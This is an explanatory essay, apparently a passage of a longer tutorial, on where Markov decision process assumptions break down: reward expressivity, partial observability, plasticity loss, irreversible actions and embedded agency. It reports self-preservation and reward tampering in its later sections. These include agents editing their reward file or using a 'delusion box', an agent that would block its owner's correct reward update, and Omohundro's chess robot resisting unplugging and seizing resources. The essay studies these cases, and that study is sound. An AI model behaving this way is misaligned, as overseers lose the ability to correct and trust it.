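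A weighted sum also fails if the goals have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a person who can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and this person discounts play at γ = 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with γ = 0.9. Adding up the two discounted totals gives:

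| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the figures are the same, so the person plays again, and ends up with the worst plan in the table. The workshop's owner also kept postponing a repair, but only because the owner's discount rate fell with delay. Here each goal has a constant discount rate, and the person keeps postponing work because the goals are added together.

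Pitis proves that no Markov reward can combine goals whose discount factors differ. The proof assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the first four axioms and stay consistent over time, and that two plans are equally good overall whenever they are equally good for each separate goal. This matters for a household robot that serves two people, who may not be equally patient.

Skalse and Abate's last class of tasks concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. An example is "always be able to return to where you started". In a single environment, a designer can write a reward for this task by listing the states from which return is possible and penalizing all the others. But the list changes with the environment, so no single reward works in all of them. The designer therefore has to know the environment before writing the reward, although a learning program is most useful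 in environments that nobody knows.

### What a longer memory can restore

Many of these failures disappear if the state includes more of the past. The hospital robot needs to remember only which side it used last. A reward of 1 each time it keeps to the same side then makes only the matching policies optimal. The cautious owner needs a running total of earnings. The reward for each step is the increase in the square root of that total, so earning 5 brings a reward of 2.24 at the start and 0.25 once the total has reached 100.

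The same method works for any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history through that step minus the utility of the history before it. The undiscounted sum of these rewards is the utility of the whole history. The fifth axiom is therefore unnecessary if the reward can depend on the whole history. Silver and colleagues describe an environment that can respond to the whole history, which explains how they can include risk aversion among the goals that rewards express.

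Adding the running total to the state takes more memory and experience. If the total can take 1,000 values, the workshop has 2,000 states instead of two, and a program that learns from a table has to try each action many times in each state. Remembering the full history takes far more of both, because the number of possible histories can double every morning. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to calculate such a reward.

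Sometimes the state needs only a short summary of the past. Pitis solves the problem of work and play by multiplying each goal's weight by its own discount factor every day. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Playing again and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person keeps to the plan. This adds only one number per goal to the state. However, the first day's priorities then determine the priorities on every later day, which is harder to defend if the "days" are generations of people. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade.

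More memory does not help with goals that violate the first four axioms. Even a reward that depended on the complete history of every trip could not express the taxi company's limit on average harm. Designers can instead use several rewards. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the hospital robot, two are enough. The first gives 1 for keeping left in the first corridor and −1 for keeping left in the second, and the other is its negative. If both averages must be at least zero, only the matching policies are allowed. Algorithms exist for limits, strict priorities and aversion to risk, but they solve a different problem from maximizing one expected total.

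The reward hypothesis is therefore false for Markov rewards if every preference can count as a goal. If rewards can depend on the whole history, the hypothesis holds for every goal that satisfies the first four axioms, but then it adds little to what von Neumann and Morgenstern already proved.

### From a reward on paper to a program that earns it

These theorems address whether a suitable reward exists, not whether people can write it down. Littman and colleagues, quoted by Abel and colleagues, observe that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". The designer of a household robot might have preferences that satisfy all five axioms and still not know those figures. Asking people to score the robot as it works avoids the need for a complete list of figures, but Abel and colleagues cite experiments in which people's scores depended on an agent's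 whole policy as well as its latest action. Many programs that infer a reward from human choices are built on the assumption that a Markov reward explains those choices, but Skalse and Abate warn that this assumption will often be wrong.

Even a correct reward may not produce the intended behavior. Abel and colleagues leave the learning process out of their analysis, so their results do not show whether a program will find the policy that a reward makes optimal. The score in Montezuma's Revenge was a good statement of the goal, but DeepMind's program scored nothing because it never reached the first points. It is a separate question whether a program that does learn will pursue the reward itself or tamper with the signal.

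The workshop passes the first two tests easily because its owner wants only money, and 10, 4 and −5 are the right figures. But a Q-learning program that explores too little may never learn to repair the machine.

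## When does a fixed Markov state describe the world?

So far, the workshop owner could see whether the machine was good or worn. Suppose instead that the wear is hidden, and the owner sees only the one item the machine makes each day. A good machine makes a defective item on 20% of days, and a worn machine does so on 60%. The owner can't see the day's earnings either, because earnings of 10 or 4 would reveal whether the machine is worn.

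The latest item, defective or sound, is not a Markov state, because earlier items also help predict the next one. Suppose the machine is equally likely to be good or worn, and the owner runs it for two days. The chance of a defect on the third day is 50% if both items were sound, but 56% if the first was defective and the second sound. The machine's true condition is still a Markov state, but the owner can't see it.

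As with rewards that depend on the past, adding the full history to the state would restore the Markov property, but the number of possible histories can double every day. A shorter memory needs fewer states but may leave out relevant information. CHAI's *Mitigating Partial Observability in Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) describes a way to detect such omissions by comparing different estimates of the same value. Temporal-difference learning relies on the Markov property, while averaging complete reward totals does not, so a lasting gap between their estimates suggests that the state is incomplete.

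### Beliefs as states

An owner who knows the table can compress the whole history into one number, the probability that the machine is worn. This is the owner's **belief**. If it is 0.5 in the morning and the day's item is defective, the new belief is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75

There is still a 0.25 chance that the machine was good when it made the item, and half of such machines wear out by the next morning. So the probability that the machine is worn at the start of the next day is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. After a sound item, it would be 0.667.

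Once the owner has calculated the belief correctly, no further detail about the past improves the forecast, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The beliefs therefore form a Markov process, and the owner again has an MDP, whose possible states are all the numbers from 0 to 1. The original problem is a **partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP)**, which is an MDP plus a list of possible observations and their probabilities.

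The wartime gun test had already used a probability as its state, but firing did not change the gun. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) traces the use of beliefs in control to work by Stratonovich, Åström and Dynkin in the early 1960s. In *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, Åström (1965) studied a hidden state that changes and responds to the controller. He proved that this problem is equivalent to one with full information about beliefs, as Bowyer (2021) explains in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*. Åström also proved that the best result lies between what a controller could achieve by seeing the state and by seeing nothing.

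The workshop illustrates these limits. Suppose γ is 0.9, the machine starts out good, and repairing a good machine by mistake also costs 5 and loses a day's work.

| What the owner sees | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The wear | Repair whenever the machine is worn | 53.4 |
| Only the items | Repair when the belief reaches about 0.97 | 51.8 |
| Nothing | Repair after every six days of running | 51.6 |

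The owner who sees only the items has to be almost certain that the machine is worn before repairing it. If the machine is worn, putting off the repair for a day loses only about 0.16. If it is good, repairing it today instead of tomorrow loses about 5.84. The repair is therefore worthwhile only if the owner's belief that the machine is worn is above 5.84/6, or about 0.97. For a new machine, the belief reaches that level if the machine makes defective items on its second and third days.

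### How hard is a POMDP to solve?

There are infinitely many beliefs, so the owner cannot list a value for each. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) gives a method that avoids this problem. Its example is also a machine, which makes one product an hour. Each finished product gives evidence about whether the machine's two hidden parts have failed.

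Their method compares complete plans, each of which specifies an action after every possible series of observations. A plan has one value if the machine is good and another if it is worn, and its value at any belief b is the weighted average of the two. In the workshop, never repairing is worth 50.9 − 10.9b, while repairing today and never again is worth 40.8 at every belief. Each plan's value is therefore a straight line when plotted against b, and the highest line at each belief gives the best value there. With a fixed number of days left there are finitely many plans, so a finite list of lines describes the whole value function.

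The list can be very long. In Bowyer's formula, the number of plans at each stage is the number at the next stage raised to the power of the number of observations, then multiplied by the number of actions. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 plans for one day, 8 for two days, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Most of these plans are never the best at any belief, and a program can discard them, but finding them also takes work.

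POMDPs came to AI from operations research in the 1990s, when Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman proposed them as a basis for planning and offered a faster algorithm in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). Their later paper describes a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot might be almost sure it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It could be a mistake for the robot to act as if the likelier floor were certain, and it might do better to read a sign first. This requires no special rule in a POMDP, because an action's value depends on what it reveals as well as what it changes.

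Even so, the exact method of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical at about 15 states and 15 observations. With approximations, they found a very good solution to an 89-state corridor problem. Faster computers alone would not remove the difficulty. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving POMDPs over a fixed horizon is PSPACE-complete, which means that a fast method for all of them would also provide fast methods for a huge class of problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that with an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves a given level of reward.

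When the state is hidden, there may not even be a best policy. In an example from Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille's *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, one action has a 50% chance of permanently switching the hidden state to a better one. The other action gives a reward of 1 a day, but only if the switch has happened, and the decision-maker never sees the rewards. After seven attempts, the chance that the switch has not happened is 1 in 128. When γ is close enough to 1, an eighth attempt is still worth a day without reward, and so is a ninth. Yet a decision-maker who keeps trying forever earns nothing. Some policies come as close as we like to the best possible value, but none is exactly optimal for every γ close to 1. Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists when the state is visible.

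### When the rules change

An MDP is also **stationary**, meaning that its probabilities and rewards stay the same over time. Like the Markov property, this depends on what the state includes. If machines wear out faster in summer, adding the season to the state makes the probabilities fixed again, but this kind of fix works only when someone has identified the cause.

The shrinking step sizes that guarantee that Q-learning converges in a stationary world can prevent a program from adapting when the world changes. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, early and late experience count about equally. Suppose a program uses these steps to estimate a machine's daily chance of wear, which is 0.5 for 1,000 days until a better lubricant cuts it to 0.1. A hundred days later, the estimate will still be about 0.46. A constant step size of 0.1 would bring the estimate close to 0.1 within a few weeks,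 but the estimate would keep fluctuating even if the chance of wear stayed the same.

Other learning agents cause changes that are harder to model, because they do not follow fixed rules. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors finds that its rival favors rock, and learns to play paper. A rival that is also learning will switch to scissors, and the program's estimate of paper's value will be wrong because the program acted on it. In principle the state could include everything the rival has learned, but the program can't observe that.

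### A world too big to store

A world can also seem to change when an agent is too small to represent it fully. Suppose the chance of wear is 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter, and a program can store only one estimate of it. The best fixed estimate is 0.5, which is wrong in both seasons. A program that keeps updating its estimate will do better in most weeks, even though the yearly pattern never changes.

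Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024) is that many problems are like this. The agent in such problems is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). More computing power may not close the gap, because it also makes the world more complex. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the "Platonic representation hypothesis" that larger models trained on more tasks converge toward the same description of reality. If that is right, a large enough model could learn the world once and then act well without further learning.

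In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the big world hypothesis by making the agent part of the environment, so that it always has less capacity than the whole. They prove that such an agent faces a POMDP and does worse if it ever stops learning. The second result depends on their choice of objective, which measures how well an agent keeps adapting its behavior. An agent with an ordinary goal might lose little if it stopped learning. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing the MDP with a model based on histories.

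### Losing the ability to learn

If agents need to keep learning, their networks must stay able to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this by training networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% of test pictures right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. This **loss of plasticity** differs from forgetting because the networks were failing at new tasks, not old ones.

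Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a common RL algorithm. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and by 20 million it was failing in every episode. An RL program's data change as its behavior changes, even if the world stays the same. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar decline in programs that cycled through Atari games.

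In the failing networks, many units had become inactive and the weights had grown. Dohare and colleagues largely solved the problem by occasionally resetting the least-used units to random values, a method they call continual backpropagation. In one image experiment, they reset roughly one unit in a layer every 200 updates. A penalty on large weights also helped. They found that normalization, which rescales signals inside a network, made the problem worse. However, *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that one form, layer normalization, helps.

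Larger networks lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually learned more slowly, though the effect was fairly small. Doubling a model's size delayed the decline by a factor of about 1.8. If that trend continued to a billion parameters, about three times the largest size tested, the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The three smallest models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Inactive units and large weights did not reliably track the decline, and its cause in language models remains unknown.

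Developers usually avoid the problem by training a network, freezing its weights before release, and later training a new network on both old and new data. The frozen network cannot lose plasticity, but it also cannot update its weights as the world changes.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

When Bellman proved in 1957 that the long-run average reward is the same from every starting state, he assumed that every action in every state has at least some fixed positive chance of leading to each state. The workshop doesn't meet this condition, because a machine under repair is never worn the next morning. Bellman noted that weaker conditions would also be enough, such as requiring the positive chance only over several steps. The workshop meets this weaker condition in two steps under the repair policy. The essential requirement was that the states form one linked system rather than "two independent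 systems arbitrarily considered as one system".

Theories of learning often use a weaker version, in which some policy can get from any state to any other. A program that makes a mistake can then always get back to where it was. The workshop meets this condition because the owner can repair a worn machine. The time this takes also matters. In 2010 Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published an algorithm with a guaranteed limit on the total reward it loses while learning, and that limit is proportional to the "diameter" of the MDP. The diameter is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. The workshop's diameter is two days, the average time for a good machine to wear out.

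An irreversible action makes this kind of guarantee impossible. Suppose the machine has a fast setting that nobody has tried. It may be safe and earn 20 a day forever, or it may destroy the machine on first use, after which the workshop earns nothing. The long-run averages are:

| Program | If the setting is safe | If it is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the fast setting | 20 | 0 |
| Never tries it | 5 | 5 |
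| Best possible | 20 | 5 |

The two cases look identical until the program uses the setting. A program that tries it may lose everything, and one that never tries it may give up 15 a day forever. Later experience can't make up for the wrong choice, so no learning rule can guarantee a nearly optimal average in both cases.

The proof for Q-learning does not apply here either, because a program cannot keep trying an action that destroys the machine. The program could learn about the setting safely in a simulator, but only if the simulator's builder already knew that the setting might destroy the machine.

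An owner who must decide without a simulator needs to estimate the probability that the setting is safe. If the owner cares only about the average outcome, trying the setting is worthwhile when that probability is above 5/20, or one in four. The estimate must come from something other than trial and error on this machine, such as the manufacturer's tests.

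## Is the agent separate from its environment and its reward?

So far, a bad decision could destroy the workshop's machine but not the program controlling it, and nothing in the workshop could change how the program chose its actions. But a real program runs on a computer, which might stand a few feet from the machine and store the reward figures in a file on its disk.

### Where the agent stops

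In the standard diagram of RL, the agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards. Sutton and Barto's textbook treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors are therefore outside the agent, and so are an animal's muscles. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, so the agent may still know exactly how its environment works.

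The source of the reward is also outside the agent, even if it is inside the robot's body. Sutton and Barto put it there because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will. In the workshop, the agent is only the part of the program that picks "run" or "repair", and the file of reward figures is part of the environment.

But agents can change their environments. A program that can write to the disk can edit the file, just as it can repair the machine.

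### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an ideal agent for an unknown environment. Because the environment's probabilities are unknown, AIXI replaces them in the Bellman equations with a universal estimate based on the lengths of computer programs. Its state is its whole history of actions and observations, so it needs no shorter Markov state. The theory assumes only that a computer could calculate the environment's probabilities.

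Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's rule in one line. At step k of a life of m steps, it takes the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after argmax, max and each Σ show what that sign ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | A program that could be the environment, which takes in actions and puts out observations (o) and rewards (r) |
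| Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The total weight of all programs that fit the history so far and the future under consideration. ℓ(q) is a program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | The reward from now until the end |
| Σ(oₘrₘ) | A weighted sum over everything that could happen at the last step |
| max(aₘ) | The choice of the best last action |
| … | The same two operations for each step in between |
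| argmax(aₖ) | The choice of the action to take now |

This is backward induction, with program lengths in place of known probabilities. Trying the fast setting was worthwhile if the chance that it was safe exceeded one in four, but the workshop's owner had no estimate of that chance. AIXI gets one from the program lengths. Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. In one, 100 bits long, the fast setting destroys the machine. In the other, 102 bits long, it is safe. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the chance that the setting is safe is one in five, and AIXI does not try it. If the second program were 101 bits long, the chance would be one in three, and AIXI would try it.

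Program lengths depend on which computer runs the programs. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that changing the computer alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but in this example a single bit is enough to reverse the decision.

No computer can run AIXI, because no general procedure can find all the programs that fit a history. Hutter describes a limited version that considers only agents that are at most l bits long and take at most time t per step. Its computation time grows as t × 2ˡ, and 2ˡ is about 10³⁰ when l is 100.

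### A computation that nothing can alter

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange symbols but have "mutually inaccessible work tapes". In the formula, each program q receives only the agent's actions and has no access to the calculation that produced them. Each later "max" assumes that AIXI will still exist at that step and choose the best action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is running his mind.

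Suppose a power surge would corrupt the workshop's program so that it never repaired a worn machine again. At γ = 0.9, a good machine would then be worth 50.9 instead of 53.4. A planner that assumes it will always choose well later would still value the machine at 53.4, so it would not pay for surge protection. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that it will choose differently after a surge. It can only approximate the effect by considering a program q in which the world stops responding to repair commands.

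Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic" and contrast them with **embedded agents**, which are part of the world they act on. An embedded agent has no clearly defined input or output channels. It is made of the same kind of parts as its environment, and it can reason about itself and change itself. As in the big world hypothesis, it is also too small to hold the complete model of the world that AIXI's method requires.

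It is even hard to define what choosing means for such an agent. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, the probability of taking the $5 is zero. The usual formula for the expected value of taking the $5 then divides zero by zero.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

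If the program found a proof of P, it would take the $5 and get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. So, given enough time, the program proves P and takes the $5.

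A Q-learning program would avoid this trap by trying both bills, though it could not do the same with irreversible actions.

### Putting the agent inside the world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary in two steps. They first store the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can rewrite them, while a separate device still runs the code. They then let the environment run the code as well. The value of an agent becomes

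V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜu(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains at time t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces it. The utility u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight on time t.

This looks like a Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with no "max". Once the agent is running, the environment computes everything that follows, so the formula leaves no later choices to optimize. The only maximization is over the first program, π₁, of limited length. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define this program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. This is close to the older reading of an MDP, in which an analyst chooses a plan and something else carries it out, except that here the programmers are also part of the environment.

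Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. The best π₁ is the starting arrangement of cells that keeps the heart intact longest on average. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and after a few steps it may be impossible to tell where the agent ends.

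Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The formula defines the best program but gives no practical way to find it. It also depends entirely on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit they know too little about ρ.

Wyeth and Hutter try a smaller change, in which AIXI predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They prove that for some sequences of actions, this agent never learns to predict even a world that repeats each action back to it. The proof uses actions chosen to mislead the agent, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever form such a sequence. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities add to 1 solves the problem in worlds without randomness.

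Predicting one's own actions can also change which action is best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the copy as a separate part of the environment will defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does. An agent that predicts itself and the copy together expects them to act alike, so it cooperates to get 3 rather than 1.

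Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since the agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will do but does not cause it. Meulemans and colleagues defend it and prove that agents of this kind settle into stable behavior if the possibilities they consider include the true universe with themselves in it. They show that this condition is met only for idealized agents that consider every computable universe.

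### The delusion box

An agent inside the world may also be able to tamper with its own sensors. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent can give the box a program that rewrites its observations, including the reward, before they reach the agent.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves it alone. Setting the box to show a reward of 1 forever is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), because no reward can exceed 1. An agent that maximizes reward will therefore use the box once

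P > 1/(2 − r̄)

if not sooner. The threshold is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% when r̄ is 0.9, so an agent that already does well may need to be surer of the box.

Agents with other aims also manipulate their own observations. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations fakes them, and an agent that aims to predict its observations makes them predictable. Ring and Orseau found one exception, an agent that uses its observations to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It has no reason to manipulate them, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

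Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. A reward maximizer with a delusion box can get the maximum reward at every step as long as its code stays intact. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. Their result applies to an optimal agent that already knows its environment, and they offer most of their claims as arguments rather than full proofs. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne later used similar reasoning in an argument about AI risk.

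### Which reward function judges the future?

An agent with a delusion box can fake the information on which its reward is based. It could instead rewrite the reward function itself, as the workshop's program could by editing its file. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask which agents have a reason to do either in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

**Causal influence diagrams** use squares for decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, with arrows showing what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. For an ordinary RL agent, one path runs from today's action through tomorrow's state to tomorrow's reward, as the designer intended. Another runs from today's action through tomorrow's reward function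 to tomorrow's reward, so the agent could have a reason to tamper with the reward function. The absence of such a path would rule out that reason, but its presence doesn't prove that the agent has one, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function. In the workshop, suppose the machine is good, γ is 0.9, and the program can spend a day editing the file so that every later step gives a reward of 20, whatever the program does. The machine stands idle that day and produces no reward.

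An agent that maximizes the signal adds up the rewards it will receive. Editing the file is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20/(1 − 0.9) = 180 and carrying on as usual is worth 53.4, so the agent edits the file.

An agent that uses its current reward function scores the same future with rewards of 10, 4 and −5. After the edit, every action would earn the same reward, so the agent would have no reason to repair the machine. If it kept running the machine and never repaired it, editing would be worth 0 + 0.9 × 50.9, or 45.8, under the current reward function.

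| Agent | Carry on as usual | Edit the file | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the signal | 53.4 | 180 | Edit |
| Uses its current reward function | 53.4 | 45.8 | Carry on |

Both agents predict the same events. They differ only in which version of the file they use to score them.

But the second agent is harder to correct. Suppose the price of a repair has risen from 5 to 8, and the owner will update the file tonight. The program will then stop repairing worn machines, which lowers the value of a good machine from 53.4 to 50.9 by today's figures. A program that foresees this would give up as much as 2.5 in value to block the update. Blocking it would be useful if the new figure came from a billing fault, but here the new figure is correct.

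Everitt and colleagues describe another version of the program that plans as if it will always act on today's figures. It values a good machine at 53.4 with or without the update, so it has no reason to give up anything to block the update. The designer deliberately builds in this false assumption about the program's own future.

They compare these designs in a small grid world. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly gives more reward for rocks until the agent passes a user who corrects the function. The agent can also reach squares that change the reward function directly.

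| Agent | Behavior in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the signal | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores changes | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the right goal | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

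The last design works only if the designer has correctly specified how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. If not, the agent may ignore a correction it should accept.

Using the current reward function does not stop an agent from faking its observations. If the workshop's reward function reads the billing records, false records will score well under the current function too. Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations, so a program that knows the records are false would gain nothing from them. This needs an accurate model, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

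Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and they analyze agents that plan optimally. Experiments are needed to show whether programs trained on reward actually tamper with it. The designs that Everitt and colleagues propose also don't help if the original reward describes the wrong task.

### Is the boundary a harmless choice?

Sutton and Barto treat the boundary between agent and environment as a matter of convenience. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Whoever picks the states, actions and rewards for a particular task also fixes the boundary.

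The workshop largely supports this view. An analyst can add the file's contents to the state and "edit the file" to the actions. A garbled program can be another state, where the only action is running the machine. The result is an ordinary MDP, and the Bellman equation gives the right values for surge protection and tampering.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard MDP cannot show which actions count as tampering, because tampering appears in it only as an action that leads to more reward. Someone has to specify which part of the state is the reward function and which changes to it are legitimate. Moving the boundary between agent and environment is therefore harmless when calculating the best policy for a given reward, but the calculation does not show whether that policy serves the agent's owner. Moving the boundary also does not tell an agent how to reason about its own choices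 or those of its copies, a problem that an analyst outside the environment never has to solve.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, think the field has neglected agents. Researchers have a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. Q-learning, for example, describes only one way an agent could work. Abel and colleagues call this focus on environments the first dogma. The second is that learning ends when the agent finds a solution, and the third is the reward hypothesis. They hope a standard model of an agent would help clarify embedded agency and the boundary between agent and environment. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that Abel and colleagues recommend replacing the second dogma with "adaptation" without drawing on research into evolutionary algorithms.

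A standard model might still leave open where the agent ends and its environment begins. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent gains control over its surroundings. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even whether something is an agent depends on the observer's choices. It starts from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to that goal. For a program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy can depend on which boundary is chosen.

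Goals are no easier to identify. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Any behavior is consistent with a reward that is always zero, since every policy then earns the same. So we cannot prove that the workshop's program is pursuing the reward in its file by watching it repair machines.

This argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal version for later work. They call the observer's choices arbitrary but suggest that one could choose between descriptions by how well they predict. The descriptions "it maximizes the number in the file" and "it maximizes the owner's earnings" predict the same behavior until the program can edit the file.

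## How did reward maximizers enter arguments about AI risk?

An agent that plans with its current reward function, like one version of the workshop's program, may try to block changes to it. Some writers on AI risk argue more generally that a capable agent with almost any goal has reasons to protect that goal, stay switched on and gather resources. The argument began in the economics of expected utility, and researchers only later tried to prove parts of it with Markov decision processes.

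### A chess robot that resists being unplugged

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. In a 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone unplugs it, so it will try to prevent that. More energy and computing power would help it play, so it will try to get them, whoever they belong to. It will also protect its goal, because it would play less chess if it stopped valuing the game.

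Omohundro based his argument on the expected utility theorem, which goes back to von Neumann. An agent that violates the theorem's axioms can lose resources for nothing. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove such flaws and eventually maximize expected utility. Bostrom (2012) is more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will*, since an agent that nobody is trying to exploit may lose little by being inconsistent.

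None of this requires an MDP or a reward signal. Omohundro treats a robot that pursues a signal as a special case with an extra weakness, because it could tamper with its count of wins.

Ideal reward maximizers entered the debate as examples of what kinds of agents are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses AIXI, which maximizes whatever reward it receives, to argue that a superintelligent agent could have almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help to achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists surviving, keeping one's goals, improving one's thinking and technology, and acquiring more resources.

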